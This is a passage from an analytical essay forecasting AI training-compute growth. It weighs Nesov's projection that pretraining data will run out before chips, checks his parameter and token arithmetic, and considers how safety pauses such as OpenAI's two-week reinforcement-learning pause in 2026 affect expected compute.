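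Nesov projects that data will run short before chips do. In his projection, the 2028 model has 7.9 trillion active parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, training it with 2 × 10^28 FLOP would process about 420 trillion tokens, close to the 400 trillion at which Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up public human text. Nesov estimates that the 2028 model could efficiently use 4.5 times as much unique data as it will have, and the 2031 model 15 times as much. Developers could repeat the data or train bigger models on it, but each operation would then improve the model less.

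Nesov's starting figure may be too high. He assumes Mythos 5 has 1.3 trillion active parameters, so by the same arithmetic, a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP would process about 170 trillion tokens. The largest dataset in the tracker of open-weight models has 40 trillion. Anthropic may have far more data than open developers, or may have made several passes over its data. If neither is true, Mythos 5 used less pretraining compute than Nesov thinks, and growth since Grok 4 has been slower.

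Other reasons to expect a slowdown don't depend on data. Epoch AI estimates that training runs will reach their most useful length around 2027, after which making them longer will no longer add to growth. And once OpenAI and Anthropic hold most of the world's chips, their compute can grow no faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI itself suggested that any return to the old trend might not last long.

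Safety pauses are a new factor that could slow growth. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on 14 August 2026 and resumed it on 28 August, according to *GPT-6*. If training compute grows 4x a year, a two-week delay reduces a run's expected compute by only about 5%. A six-month pause would halve it, but only if the company also stopped adding chips. If it kept buying them, its next run could still be as large as planned.
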